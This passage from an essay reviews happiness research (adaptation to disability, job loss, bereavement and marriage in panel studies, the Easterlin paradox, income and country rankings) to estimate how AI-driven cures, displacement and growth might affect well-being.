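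Hiller rejects this because people compare themselves with others and adapt imperfectly to what they miss. Barnes also relied on two legal scholars who wrote that people who become disabled typically lose little or no enjoyment of life permanently. Hiller checked their sources and found that most of them show only that disabled people live good lives, which is a weaker claim. Some of the harm is also unrelated to exclusion. Multiple sclerosis, for example, disrupts sleep, which ramps and employment laws would not fix. Hiller, who has lived with chronic migraines for decades, makes the same point about pain.

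The philosophers Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo argue that nobody can know how a particular life would have gone without the disability, and that lives vary too much for generalisations to hold. Hiller answers that smokers also differ greatly, yet large studies could still show that smoking causes cancer.

Hiller has the stronger case about averages, but the panel data don't refute Barnes. Hiller concedes that no large study has separated the effects of disability itself from those of exclusion. Lucas controlled for work and income, but not for stigma or inaccessible buildings. Barnes can accept the panels' finding that disability lowers satisfaction in Britain and Germany as they are.

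### Recovery and cure

If people adapt only partly to an illness, the model of aspirations predicts that a cure will bring a lasting gain, though smaller than the initial one. Suppose an illness at first puts a person 0.6 points below their baseline, and they adapt to a third of that, which leaves them 0.4 points below. A cure would raise them by the full 0.6, to 0.2 points above their baseline, because their standards are still those of a sick person. As their standards rise again, the extra 0.2 fades, leaving a lasting gain of 0.4. If they had adapted completely, the cure would bring no lasting gain.

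The closest direct test is Kohler and Vanhoutte's comparison of older people with lasting and temporary disabilities. On average, people who regained their abilities returned to their initial level of well-being, while people who remained disabled did not. Oswald and Powdthavee found much the same in Britain. In their regression, people who had recovered were 0.055 points below their usual level, which is indistinguishable from zero, while people who were still severely disabled after three years were about 0.4 points below. The difference of 0.35 points is about 0.27 SD. At the rate that Lindqvist and colleagues found in Sweden, a lottery prize of about $700,000 would raise life satisfaction by that much.

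The yearly interviews showed no sign of the temporary bonus the model predicts. It may have faded between interviews, or people may adapt to disability in some way other than lowering their standards.

Neither study is an experiment, and people who recover probably had milder conditions from the start. Most of them were also disabled too briefly to adapt much. Someone cured after twenty years might gain less, or the cure might disrupt a life built around the disability. Recovering naturally from a broken hip also differs somewhat from receiving a new treatment for paralysis, although the restored abilities could be similar.

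Chronic pain seems harder to get used to than many disabilities. De Hond and colleagues describe a study by Paul McNamee and Silvia Mendolia that found some adaptation to it among women and none among men. Relief should then bring a lasting gain, especially to men. People seem to adapt better to kidney failure. Oswald and Powdthavee cite a study that repeatedly asked dialysis patients about their mood and found little sign that they were less happy than healthy people. If that is right, a new kidney might lengthen their lives and free their time without improving their everyday mood much.

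For older Europeans, though, disability seems to affect mood more than how they judge their lives. In Kohler and Vanhoutte's data, its onset worsened depressive symptoms by 0.27 SD but lowered life satisfaction by only 0.11 SD. Lottery money, by contrast, raised life satisfaction more than happiness. So if welfare consists of good moods, there is reason to expect AI to raise it more by curing disabling illnesses than by making people rich.

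These gains would go to people who are ill or would have become ill, mostly those severely affected, since people adapt well to mild conditions. The panels contain little evidence about people born disabled, who have no earlier level to return to. Bogart found that their higher satisfaction was associated with a positive identity as disabled people, and Replication Index warns that professionals who try to make them "normal" may undermine that identity. They might gain more from better tools than from a cure. Hiller cites a 2006 study which concluded that more assistive devices would improve disabled people's well-being, and AI could supply such devices.

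## Panel studies of jobs, marriage and bereavement

The national panels that track people before and after they become disabled also record when they lose a job, marry, divorce or lose a partner. Researchers can use these data to test whether people adapt to ordinary good and bad fortune. Of these events, job loss is the one that transformative AI could make far more common.

### How a panel separates adaptation from selection

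*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) cites evidence that unhappy people are more likely to become unemployed and happy people are more likely to marry. So if a single survey shows that unemployed people are less satisfied than workers, some of that gap may have existed before they lost their jobs.

Clark and colleagues used 20 yearly rounds of the German panel, from 1984 to 2003, with about 131,000 answers from people aged 16 to 60. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. To find out whether people adapt to unemployment, the researchers estimated

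life satisfaction = α + θ₀U₀ + θ₁U₁ + … + θ₅U₅ + other factors

Here α is a fixed effect, each person's usual level, as in the disability studies. U₀ is 1 if the person has been unemployed for less than a year and 0 otherwise, U₁ is 1 if they have been unemployed for one to two years, and so on up to U₅ for five years or more. All six θs should be about equally negative if people don't adapt, while the later ones should be closer to zero if they do.

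A second regression replaces these terms with indicators for the years before the event, because people often anticipate it. Men were 0.49 points below their usual level in the last year before a divorce and only 0.07 below in the first year after it. Much of this change was recovery from a bad final year of marriage, so using that year as the baseline would suggest that divorce made men happier almost at once.

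Comparing people's satisfaction before and after an event doesn't separate the event's effect from changes that come with age. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a 2012 study by Yap, Anusic and Lucas that matched people who married with similar people who stayed single. The newlyweds returned to their old level of satisfaction, but the single people's satisfaction fell over the same years. So the newlyweds had not fully adapted, because marriage had left them more satisfied than they would otherwise have been.

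### Six events in one panel

The German sample contained 2,106 entries into unemployment, 2,107 marriages, 679 divorces, 500 deaths of a spouse, 3,089 births and 1,604 layoffs. The table shows the effects that Clark and colleagues estimated, in points of life satisfaction.

| Event | Sex | Year before | First year | Third year | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Men | −0.27 | −0.76 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
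| Unemployment | Women | −0.23 | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.15 |
| Marriage | Men | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Marriage | Women | 0.20 | 0.39 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Divorce | Men | −0.49 | −0.07 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Divorce | Women | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Death of spouse | Men | −0.14 | −1.02 | −0.27 | 0.31 |
| Death of spouse | Women | −0.53 | −1.02 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Birth of child | Men | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.16 | −0.06 |
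| Birth of child | Women | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Layoff | Men | −0.16 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Layoff | Women | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The death of a husband or wife causes the largest drop in satisfaction, a full point, but most of it disappears by the second year. The positive numbers after five years come from comparing widowed people with people who have never married, who are about 0.19 points less satisfied than married people. Long-widowed people are only about a tenth of a point more satisfied than married people, which could be chance, so the results are not evidence that people gain from bereavement.

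The rise in happiness from marriage starts before the wedding and is gone by the third year. Replication Index argues that weddings are the wrong event to study, because lasting gains in happiness come from having a stable partner, and many couples live together long before they marry. If so, comparing the years just before and just after the wedding would miss most of the benefit.

Mothers are happier than usual around a birth, but by the child's third year both parents are slightly less happy than usual. Parents may start to use the happiness scale differently, which could hide a lasting gain.

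Unemployment is the exception. Men who had been out of work for four to five years were 0.85 points below their usual level, slightly worse than in their first year. The table understates the loss because it compares unemployed people with people outside the labour force, such as students and homemakers. Employed men were 0.23 points more satisfied than men in that group, so an unemployed man was about one point below his own level when employed. For comparison, a major health problem lowered men's satisfaction by 0.82 points.

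The long-run estimates are uncertain because few people stay unemployed for five years or more. The data include 1,089 answers from men in their first year of unemployment but only 70 from men who had been unemployed for at least five years. The evidence for women is weaker still. When Clark and colleagues counted only unbroken spells of unemployment, women adapted after four years, but men did not.

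Layoffs, by contrast, have no lasting effect in a regression that holds employment status and household income constant. This isolates the shock of dismissal from any unemployment or lost income that follows. People apparently recover from the dismissal itself within about two years, though many do not adapt to unemployment.

### Does unemployment do lasting harm?

*Life Events and Life Satisfaction* (Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this. The study used more of the same German panel, covering 40,121 people and 41,402 events, and modelled many events together because moving in with a partner, marrying and having a child often follow one another. It also found that unemployment lowers life satisfaction, but Krämer described the decreases as "relatively small and transient" in an interview reported in *Happiness and life events* (Dolan, 2024).

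The studies probably disagree mostly because they asked different questions. Clark and colleagues followed people who stayed unemployed. Krämer and colleagues preferred a model that accounted only for earlier events, so someone who lost a job and found another a year later still counted towards the average effect of unemployment. Clark and colleagues had pointed out that following everyone who enters unemployment would show more recovery, because it mixes adaptation with the boost from finding work.

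On this reading, finding a job restores people's satisfaction, while time spent unemployed does little to raise it. Replication Index reaches the same conclusion and also tests the treadmill theory. If unemployed people had lowered their standards, a new job should make them happier, at least for a while, than people who had never been out of work, but studies do not find this.

Whether people recover completely once they have a new job is less certain. *Unemployment alters the set-point for life satisfaction*, a 15-year study, found that on average people did not fully return to their former level after they were working again. Replication Index reports that later studies with better controls did not find this lasting loss, and suggests that any small remaining loss reflects lower pay. If the lasting loss is real, unemployment can lower a person's baseline; otherwise, it holds people below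 a baseline that has not changed.

### Satisfaction changes more than feelings

Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined results from 188 publications on 65,911 people, who were followed through four family events and four work events. Most events affected how people judged their lives more strongly and consistently than how they felt. How desirable an event is supposed to be did not explain its effects.

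The meta-analysis mostly had to compare feelings in one study with satisfaction in another. Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing*, measured both in the same Australians from 2002 to 2016. They used the usual life satisfaction question and nine questions about mood and energy, and estimated the effect of each of 18 events while holding the other events constant.

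People's feelings returned to normal within two years of every good event, but their life satisfaction stayed higher after retirement and after a large financial gain. Separation, serious illness or injury, and a large financial loss lowered both feelings and satisfaction, with no sign of adaptation over the next four years. No event had an overall positive effect on both feelings and satisfaction.

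The Australian results lend some support to the idea that people adapt more fully to gains than to losses, since feelings returned to normal after good events but not after some bad ones. Bereavement doesn't fit this pattern well, though, because it is among the worst things that can happen to someone, yet most of its effect fades.

Studies disagree about how quickly the damage fades. Clark and colleagues found that most of it had gone within two years, while *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* reports that recovery takes about seven years and that some people may never recover completely. Asselmann and Specht (2023), in *Dramatic effects but fast adaptation*, studied 989 people who had lost a partner and 276 who had lost a child, and found large effects followed by quick adaptation. Estimates of recovery also depend on the baseline. Doré and Bolger (2018), in *Population-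 and Individual-Level Changes in Life Satisfaction Surrounding Major Life Stressors*, found in the German panel that life satisfaction was already lower for years before a divorce, the death of a spouse or unemployment, so a study that took the year before the event as normal would make recovery look more complete than it was.

In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people for 15 years. They found that after a change in marital status, people on average moved back towards their baseline happiness, but some moved back much further than others.

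The difference between feelings and satisfaction also appears at the start of unemployment. *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* surveyed German jobseekers every month to detect changes that a yearly survey would miss. Entering unemployment had no immediate effect on their moods or their sense that what they did was meaningful. Unemployed people may spend their extra free time on things they enjoy, which would offset some of the distress. If welfare consists of good moods, unemployment may do much less harm than the life-satisfaction figures suggest, at least in the first months.

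### How stable happiness is over decades

Most people do not divorce or spend a long time unemployed in any given decade, so set-point theorists also argue that happiness changes little over a lifetime. Luhmann and Intelisano report that the correlation between people's life satisfaction at two times falls as the interval grows, then levels off at about 0.30, compared with about 0.60 for personality. Someone whose life satisfaction is one standard deviation above average today can therefore expect to be only about 0.3 standard deviations above average in the distant future.

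One analysis of national panels divided the variance in life satisfaction into three roughly equal parts: one that never changes, one that changes slowly over the years, and one specific to the day of the interview, which includes careless answers. A meta-analysis found higher stable shares, 52% for life satisfaction and 42% for feelings, compared with 83% for personality. These figures are probably higher because they leave out measurement error.

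A stable third of the variation in people's answers is weaker evidence for set points than it appears, because circumstances can be stable too. Someone who has been happily married and well paid for twenty years will give similar answers throughout, whether or not they have a set point. Genes seem to account for most of the stable part, but this could be partly because they influence whom people marry and what jobs they get.

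About 20% of people in long-running panel studies have a lasting rise or fall in happiness. These changes may not show in the average, because rises and falls can cancel out.

Average well-being also changes with age. Buecker, Luhmann and colleagues, in *The Development of Subjective Well-Being Across the Lifespan*, combined 443 samples totalling 460,902 people. Life satisfaction fell by 0.56 SD between 9 and 16, rose by 0.16 SD by 70 and then fell by 0.24 SD by 96. Pleasant feelings declined by 1.71 SD over almost the whole of life, while unpleasant feelings became much less common between 22 and 60. If the typical person's feelings change this much, a baseline can't be a single number for life, although a set point could itself change with age on a biological timetable.

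### Headey's case against set points

Headey helped develop the theory that personality pulls people back to their usual level of well-being, and he later became its best-known critic. Luhmann and Intelisano describe him as arguing that a theory of well-being has to explain both why most people stay near that level and why a minority do not, whereas set-point theory explains only the stability.

At first he kept personality at the centre of his explanation. Outgoing people who rarely worry have an "upside risk" of experiencing more good events than is normal for them, and withdrawn, anxious people have a "downside risk" of experiencing more bad ones. Later he gave more weight to people's choices, such as their partner, their balance of work and leisure, their goals, and whether they exercise or volunteer. The evidence on choices is harder to interpret because people who are becoming happier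 for some other reason may also start to exercise and volunteer, and comparing people with themselves over time does not rule that out.

Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and personality trait change*, indirectly support Headey. Across seven panels with 196,256 people, they found that life events changed personality traits by an average of only 0.05 SD, less than they changed life satisfaction. If life satisfaction merely expressed personality, life events should not change it more than they change personality.

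Cummins defends set points by attributing lasting unhappiness to ongoing hardship. Unemployment fits this defence well, since people stay below their usual level of happiness while out of work and recover when they find a job. But anyone who thinks circumstances matter would predict the same pattern.

The two sides disagree most clearly about whether comfortable people can make lasting gains. Cummins's theory rules out such gains in mood, and the Australian results support him, because feelings returned to normal after every good event. The results support Headey on life satisfaction, which stayed up after retirement and financial gains. Headey has therefore shown that set points do not fix how people judge their lives, but he has not shown that people can raise their usual mood by improving their circumstances.

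Haehner and colleagues describe a middle position held by some theorists, in which personality fluctuates around a genetic set point that strong events can permanently move. Almost any result would fit this model, so it is little help in predicting the effects of abundance unless someone can specify in advance which events are strong enough to move the set point.

### What if AI takes people's jobs?

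If AI displaced many workers for good, the harm would depend on what makes unemployment so bad. The obvious explanation is lost income, which a government could replace. Replication Index finds that in the 2017 German data unemployed people were about one point less satisfied with their household income and about 0.6 points less satisfied with their housing, with smaller differences in other parts of life. It concludes that income explains most of the effect of unemployment on life satisfaction.

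However, satisfaction with income is not the same as income, and a person with no job may worry about money even when the household has enough. Clark and colleagues held household income constant and still found large drops in life satisfaction, and the pattern did not change when they dropped income and health from the regression. The Swedish lottery results offer another rough check. At about 0.7 points for each unit of log income, losing 30% of household income would lower life satisfaction by about 0.25 points, and losing half would lower it by about 0.5. Neither is enough to explain a gap of one point, although the lottery figure may understate the effect of losing money, since it comes from people who gained some.

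*In health and unemployment* describes a study by Nikolova and Ayhan of German couples in which one partner lost a job because their company closed. Studying closures helps separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of already being unhappy, since one employee's unhappiness rarely causes a company to close. The other partner's life satisfaction fell by about a quarter as much as that of the person who lost the job, regardless of household income. Replacing lost wages would probably help a good deal, but most of the evidence suggests that much of the harm would remain.

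The remaining possible explanations for the harm of unemployment are the loss of status, daily routine and purpose, and the expectation that adults should work. Retirement helps to tell these apart, because retired people also lose their routine and their colleagues. Kettlewell and colleagues found that retirement brought a lasting rise in life satisfaction and left feelings about the same, while Krämer and colleagues found no clear effect. Losing the structure of a working day therefore can't by itself cause the harm that unemployment does.

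Retirement is an imperfect comparison because most people can plan for it, many choose when to do it, and they usually have a pension. They also do not lose status, as Replication Index points out, because nobody expects a seventy-year-old to have a job. Still, not working seems to do much less harm than looking for work and failing to find it. In the German regressions, men were only 0.23 points less satisfied when outside the labour force than when employed, but about one point less satisfied when unemployed.

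If part of the harm of unemployment comes from falling short of what other people expect, it should shrink when many people are out of work. Andrew Clark's 2003 paper *Unemployment as a Social Norm* argued for this using British panel data. Friehe and Pfeifer (2025) also list the local unemployment rate among the factors that affect how much unemployment hurts. But Krämer told Dolan that unemployment lowered happiness more in the 1990s and early 2000s, when far more Germans were unemployed. He thought the effect was probably smaller now because new jobs are easier to find.

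Widespread unemployment can make being out of work less shameful but also harder to escape. If AI displaced many workers, which effect was larger would depend on what society expected of them. If they had a secure income and nobody expected them to look for work, their position would resemble retirement, and the loss of happiness might be small. If benefits still required them to apply for jobs that no longer existed, they would face the stigma of unemployment with no prospect of finding work.

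Some of the harm could arrive before the jobs disappear. In the German panel, men were already 0.15 points below their usual level three to four years before they became unemployed. This may reflect worsening conditions at work as well as worry about the future. *In health and unemployment* cites a German study in which fear of job loss harmed the mental well-being of workers' spouses, especially in single-income households.

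Suppose that each displaced worker permanently lost one point of life satisfaction and that higher incomes raised satisfaction at the Swedish rate. If AI displaced 10% of workers, a 15% rise in everyone's income would keep workers' average satisfaction unchanged. If it displaced half of them, incomes would have to double, and if it displaced all of them, incomes would have to slightly more than quadruple. These illustrative figures assume that people benefit as much from getting richer together as a lottery winner does from getting richer alone, and they leave out the effect on partners. They also describe only the average. If everyone's income doubled and half of all workers lost their jobs, those who kept their jobs would be about half a point more satisfied, while those who lost them would be about half a point less satisfied.

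## Economic growth and differences between countries

Transformative AI might make whole countries richer at once. Studies of lottery winners, who get richer alone, measure only *a*, the effect of one's own income, and not *b*, the effect of comparison with others. National data on income and happiness are the most direct evidence about *a* − *b*, the gain from getting richer together, and economists have argued over them for fifty years.

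### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier as the country grew richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) describes the modern version of the claim, in which richer people and countries are happier at any one time, but over the long run, countries whose economies grow faster do not become happier any faster. Happiness here means how people judge their lives, not their moods.

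The paradox is consistent with rising happiness. It would hold if life satisfaction rose equally in a stagnant country and a booming one. A single country in which income and happiness both rose would not refute it, since something else could have made people happier.

To test the claim, Easterlin and O'Connor (2025), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, calculate two numbers for each country. One is the average yearly change in happiness, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the country's survey results. The other is the average yearly growth of real GDP per person over the same period. They then fit a line across all the countries:

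yearly change in happiness = constant + γ × (growth rate in %)

If the paradox holds, γ is close to zero. The surveys have to cover a long period, because happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards. A series that covers only the recovery would show income and happiness rising together even if neither ended up higher than before the recession. Easterlin and O'Connor therefore use only countries with at least 12 years of data. This leaves 67 countries in the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study, some with 39 years of data, and 123 in the Gallup World Poll, which began in 2005.

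Easterlin and O'Connor's most disputed decision is to leave 13 Eastern European countries out of their main test. Incomes there collapsed with communism, and the surveys started near the bottom of the slump or later, so they recorded only the recovery. The table shows the averages for each group in the longer data set, where life satisfaction runs from 1 to 10.

| Group | Countries | Growth per year | Yearly change in life satisfaction |
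|---|---|---|---|
| Transition countries surveyed only during recovery | 13 | 5.1% | 0.092 |
| Other transition countries | 10 | 2.9% | 0.036 |
| Less developed countries | 21 | 4.2% | 0.024 |
| Developed countries | 23 | 2.3% | 0.002 |

Without the 13 countries, γ is 0.001, so a country that grew one percentage point faster would need 1,000 years to gain one extra point of happiness. In the Gallup data, without any transition countries, γ is 0.002, which implies 500 years. O'Connor adds that even the largest estimate in the study implies about 100 years.

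These figures seem negligible partly because one extra percentage point of growth is a small change. Sustained for 100 years, it multiplies income by 2.7, which raises log income by one unit. Multiplying γ by 100 therefore gives the number of points per unit of log income, which can be compared with the lottery results. The main estimate becomes 0.1 points and the largest becomes 1 point, against about 0.7 for Swedish lottery winners.

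The main estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.002, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5 points per unit of log income. Easterlin and O'Connor are right that these data show no reliable long-run benefit from growth, but they do not rule out a benefit of 0.4 points, which would be worth having.

### The case against the paradox

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that there is no paradox. They found that happiness rises with the logarithm of income at a similar rate within countries, between countries and over time. They also found that the Japanese survey, a famous example of flat happiness during rapid growth, had changed its questions. In periods when the wording stayed the same, happiness and GDP rose together. In her chapter on AI, Stevenson relies on this work to argue that average well-being could rise a lot if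 the gains from AI were shared broadly.

Easterlin replied that such studies mix short-term and long-term growth rates, which makes a flat relationship between growth and happiness look like a rising one. For example, a later paper by Stevenson, Wolfers and Daniel Sacks split European records, some of them 30 years long, into ten-year periods. The objection is a good one, because a recession and recovery can dominate the result over ten years.

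Easterlin's result is also fragile. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?*, an analysis by a charity adviser, reran the Gallup regression with small changes. Easterlin and O'Connor's figures imply that doubling a country's income adds 0.17 points. If India counts as a transition economy, as China does, the gain is 0.3 points. Adding the 2020 survey also gives 0.3, and including countries with only 10 or 11 years of data gives 0.4. India affects the result this much because its income per person grew by almost 7% a year while its average rating fell by about a tenth of a point a year.

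None of these changes is clearly an improvement. India never went through a collapse like Eastern Europe's, and 2020, the first year of the pandemic, is a poor endpoint for a long-run trend. But reclassifying one country nearly doubles the estimate, so it can't support a confident claim that growth does nothing for happiness.

Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, use Gallup data from 2009 to 2019 to compare each country with itself in other years, allowing for changes that affected all countries at once. In low-income countries, an increase of one unit in log income goes with a rise of about 0.9 points. This link remains when they hold constant health, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption. In high-income countries the estimate is 1.2 points, but the margin of error is wide, from −0.3 to 2.8.

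O'Connor objects that yearly data like these mostly capture short-run swings. Oparina and colleagues acknowledge that 11 years is short, though they include unemployment in some regressions to allow for the business cycle. O'Connor also disputes the idea that growth at least helps poor countries, pointing to Nigeria, where income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while life satisfaction fell. Easterlin (2013), in *Happiness and Economic Growth*, makes the same point about China, where income quadrupled in two decades without any improvement in life satisfaction.

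Nigeria and China show that a poor country can grow very fast without becoming happier, but not that growth has no effect on average. Both countries changed in many other ways over those decades, and some of the changes may have made people unhappy. In poor countries, short-run evidence suggests that growth raises happiness, while long-run evidence is unclear. Both kinds of evidence are largely inconclusive for rich countries, which are the better guide to what AI could do for people who are already comfortable.

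### Why growth might not make people happier

One explanation for the paradox is that people's standards rise through adaptation and comparison with others. O'Connor notes that comparison alone could produce the paradox. The rich would be happier than the poor because they compare themselves with people who have less, but when everybody gets richer, nobody's relative position would improve. This is the case in which *b* is as large as *a*.

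This explanation does not easily account for differences between countries. Founders Pledge points out that if people compared themselves only with those around them, poor countries should not be much less happy than rich ones. Easterlin's answer, which O'Connor calls the head-start hypothesis, is that north-western European countries were the first to industrialise and also the first to introduce social insurance and worker protections. On this view, the policies made people happier, and wealth mostly indicates which countries started early. O'Connor compares this to life expectancy, which is higher in rich countries even though the spread of the technologies that raised it, such as sanitation, did not depend directly on GDP.

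The policies did not require great wealth. Germany began its social insurance in the 1880s, when its income per person was below $4,000 in 2011 prices. Wealth may still have helped make rich countries happier, since it pays for hospitals and pensions.

Another explanation is that growth does make people happier but has side effects that cancel the benefit. Possible side effects include congestion, pollution, ageing populations and a decline in social capital, meaning the trust and personal ties that people can rely on. As an example, Stevenson notes that the average time Americans spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020, with most of the fall coming before the pandemic.

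Some economists think the side effects of growth cause further growth. According to their theory of defensive growth, people who lose something they used to enjoy for free buy a replacement. For example, parents who no longer trust the neighbourhood pay for supervised activities and work longer to afford them. GDP rises, but the families are no better off than when the children played outside. O'Connor cites recent studies, which found that growth reduced trust in very unequal countries and that distrust and pollution were associated with higher consumption. These findings fit the theory but don't establish that unhappiness drives much of economic growth.

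If comparison is the main cause, an economy that AI made ten times as rich would have the same problem, but if side effects are the main cause, a government could try to prevent them. A study by Małgorzata Mikucka and colleagues, covering 46 countries from 1981 to 2012, supports the second, more hopeful explanation. It found that growth was more likely to go with rising life satisfaction where inequality was stable or falling and social trust did not decline.

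O'Connor also reports evidence that happiness falls more in recessions than it rises in booms. People lose more satisfaction when their income drops below what they were used to than they gain from an equal rise. If that holds for income growth from AI, a smooth rise would be much better than a volatile rise to the same level.

### Does happiness level off at high incomes?

A 2010 study of Americans by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that people's ratings of their lives kept rising with income, but their everyday emotions stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. The popular belief that money stops mattering above a certain income comes largely from this study. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had asked people at random moments how they felt, found no such plateau in their emotions.

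Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral partner. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they found that happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income for most people. It flattened out only among roughly the least happy fifth, at an income of about $100,000, and it rose faster above that level among the happiest people. They concluded that the 2010 questions, which asked only whether people had felt certain emotions the day before, could detect unhappiness but could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones. They suggested that the plateau occurs because money relieves some kinds of misery but does little for others, such as grief or depression.

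Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) found that people with fortunes in the millions or billions of dollars were more satisfied than people earning over $500,000 a year. People this wealthy are hard to survey and may be unusual in other ways. Stevenson also finds no clear point at which satisfaction stops rising with income, but warns that one might exist at incomes higher than any yet observed.

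All of these studies compare richer people with poorer ones at a single point in time, so they don't measure what happens when everyone gets richer. Easterlin could accept that there is no plateau and still expect no benefit from growth. Even without a plateau, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, going from $20,000 to $40,000 brings the same gain as going from $200,000 to $400,000, which takes ten times as much money.

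### What a tenfold rise in income might do

If AI made people ten times as rich, the natural log of their income would rise by 2.3. This would take 116 years at 2% annual growth and about nine years at 30%. Multiplying 2.3 by each estimate of the effect of income gives the implied gain.

| Source of the estimate | Points per unit of log income | Gain from a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Easterlin and O'Connor, main estimate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
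| Easterlin and O'Connor, Gallup data | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Swedish lottery, happiness | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Oparina and colleagues, comparing individuals | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Swedish lottery, life satisfaction | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, largest estimate | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The lottery rows convert effects of 0.377 SD and 0.165 SD per unit of log income into points at 1.94 points per SD, the spread of life ratings in rich countries according to Oparina and colleagues. A gain of 2.3 points would raise the world's average rating from about 5.5 to 7.8, Finland's current level, while a gain of 0.2 would be hard to notice.

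The largest estimate is an unsafe basis for prediction. It comes from transition countries in the Gallup data, many of which were still rebuilding after communism, so it may reflect recovery and better government more than income. Easterlin and O'Connor use it to show that growth has a small effect even under generous assumptions, not as their best guess. It also can't apply everywhere, because a country at 7.8 would reach 10.1 on a scale that stops at 10.

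The lottery estimate comes from a much better experiment, but a typical prize raised a household's income by only several thousand dollars a year, far less than a tenfold increase. The estimate could be too high for a whole society if winners are happier partly because they become richer than others, or too low because a prize doesn't buy better hospitals, safer streets or new medicines for everyone.

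Both calculations also assume that the logarithmic pattern continues at incomes that almost nobody has. In the Gallup data, only one person in a thousand has an income above $372,600, after adjusting for prices and household size. Anyone whose income rose from $40,000 to $400,000 would pass that mark. The pattern could break down at much lower incomes, and studies of today's very rich can't settle the question, because a few rich people in a poorer society can buy other people's time.

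The calculation also assumes that everyone's income rises by the same proportion. Suppose the richest tenth of a country starts with 40% of its income, total income rises tenfold, and the whole increase goes to them. Their incomes would be 23.5 times as high, and everyone else's would stay the same. By the lottery estimate, the rich would gain 2.3 points each, but the average gain across the country would be 0.23, about a seventh of what equal growth would bring. If the other nine tenths also minded being left behind, average happiness could fall.

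Stevenson worries about this outcome because something similar happened during the Industrial Revolution. Between 1760 and 1840, output per person in Britain rose while wages barely did, so many workers saw little benefit in their whole working lives.

### The happiest and least happy countries

Countries differ much more in happiness than any estimate in the table would predict from income alone. Voronoi's *The World's Happiest and Unhappiest Countries*, which uses data from the 2026 World Happiness Report, gives average ratings for 147 countries from 2023 to 2025. Finland scored 7.8 out of 10 and Afghanistan 1.4. Afghanistan is an outlier, but Mappr lists Sierra Leone as next lowest at 3.25, still about 4.5 points below Finland.

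Even a hundredfold difference in income would account for only 1.9 points at the rate Oparina and colleagues found among individuals. The same difference would account for 3.5 points at the rate they found between countries, but that rate halves once they also control for health, social support, freedom, generosity, corruption and the make-up of the population.

The top of the ranking also suggests that income only partly explains happiness. Smithsonian magazine's *Finland Is Named the Happiest Country in the World* (2026) lists the top five as Finland, Iceland, Denmark, Costa Rica and Sweden, and Costa Rica is far poorer than the others. NDTV's *Finland Ranked Happiest for 9th Year* (2026) quotes Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, one of the report's editors, who attributes Costa Rica's score to the quality of people's social lives and the country's stability. The report attributes the Nordic countries'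 high scores to a combination of wealth, its equal distribution, healthy lives and a welfare state that protects people in recessions.

A defender of set points could attribute these gaps to genetic differences between populations, or to cultural differences in how people use the scale. Evidence from migrants helps test both explanations, because people keep their genes when they move and probably, at first, their habits of answering surveys.

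The 2018 World Happiness Report ranked 117 countries by the happiness of their immigrants, and the ranking was almost the same as for people born there. Immigrants' ratings had moved most of the way towards local levels, although their country of origin still made a difference of 10% to 25%. This is strong evidence that living conditions account for most of the gaps in happiness between countries, but weaker evidence of how much any one person would gain, because migrants choose to move and may differ from those who stay.

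New Zealand admits a limited number of people from Tonga each year and draws names at random when too many apply. Because the draw is random, winners and losers are similar on average before anyone moves. In *Miserable Migrants?* (2015), Steven Stillman, John Gibson and colleagues compared applicants who won and moved with applicants who lost. The migrants' incomes rose enormously and their mental health improved, but they became less happy.

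It is less clear why the migrants rated their welfare higher than they remembered it being in Tonga, but no higher than the unsuccessful applicants who had stayed there rated theirs. The migrants may have adopted New Zealand standards and judged both their old and new lives by them, or they may have misremembered how content they had been.

The study shows that a huge rise in income need not make people happier, even when they move to a richer and happier country. But the migrants also left family and friends behind, while people who became rich at home through AI would not have to leave them. The study also covered only the migrants' first years abroad. Its result is a reason to be cautious about using differences between people to predict how a person's happiness will change, because the usual correlates of happiness in either country would not have predicted what happened to the migrants.

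### Lasting changes in national happiness

Average happiness changes for decades at a time, whatever the effect of growth. O'Connor reports that most countries in Easterlin and O'Connor's data became happier over the period studied. FOX 13's *World's happiest countries 2026 revealed; here's where US ranks* (2026) reports that happiness has risen in more countries than it has fallen. Afghanistan's score of 1.4 is one point below the 2.4 in the data that Røysamb's team used to simulate twins worldwide.

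The trends in everyday feelings look worse. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), negative emotions are becoming more common in every region, although positive emotions are still about twice as frequent. Young people's well-being has fallen in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as a group. These are among the richest places in the world, so wealth has not prevented the decline.

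Cummins's theory can explain the low scores in Afghanistan, where war and poverty keep people's happiness below its normal range, but it is less convincing for comfortable countries where happiness gradually rises or falls over thirty years.

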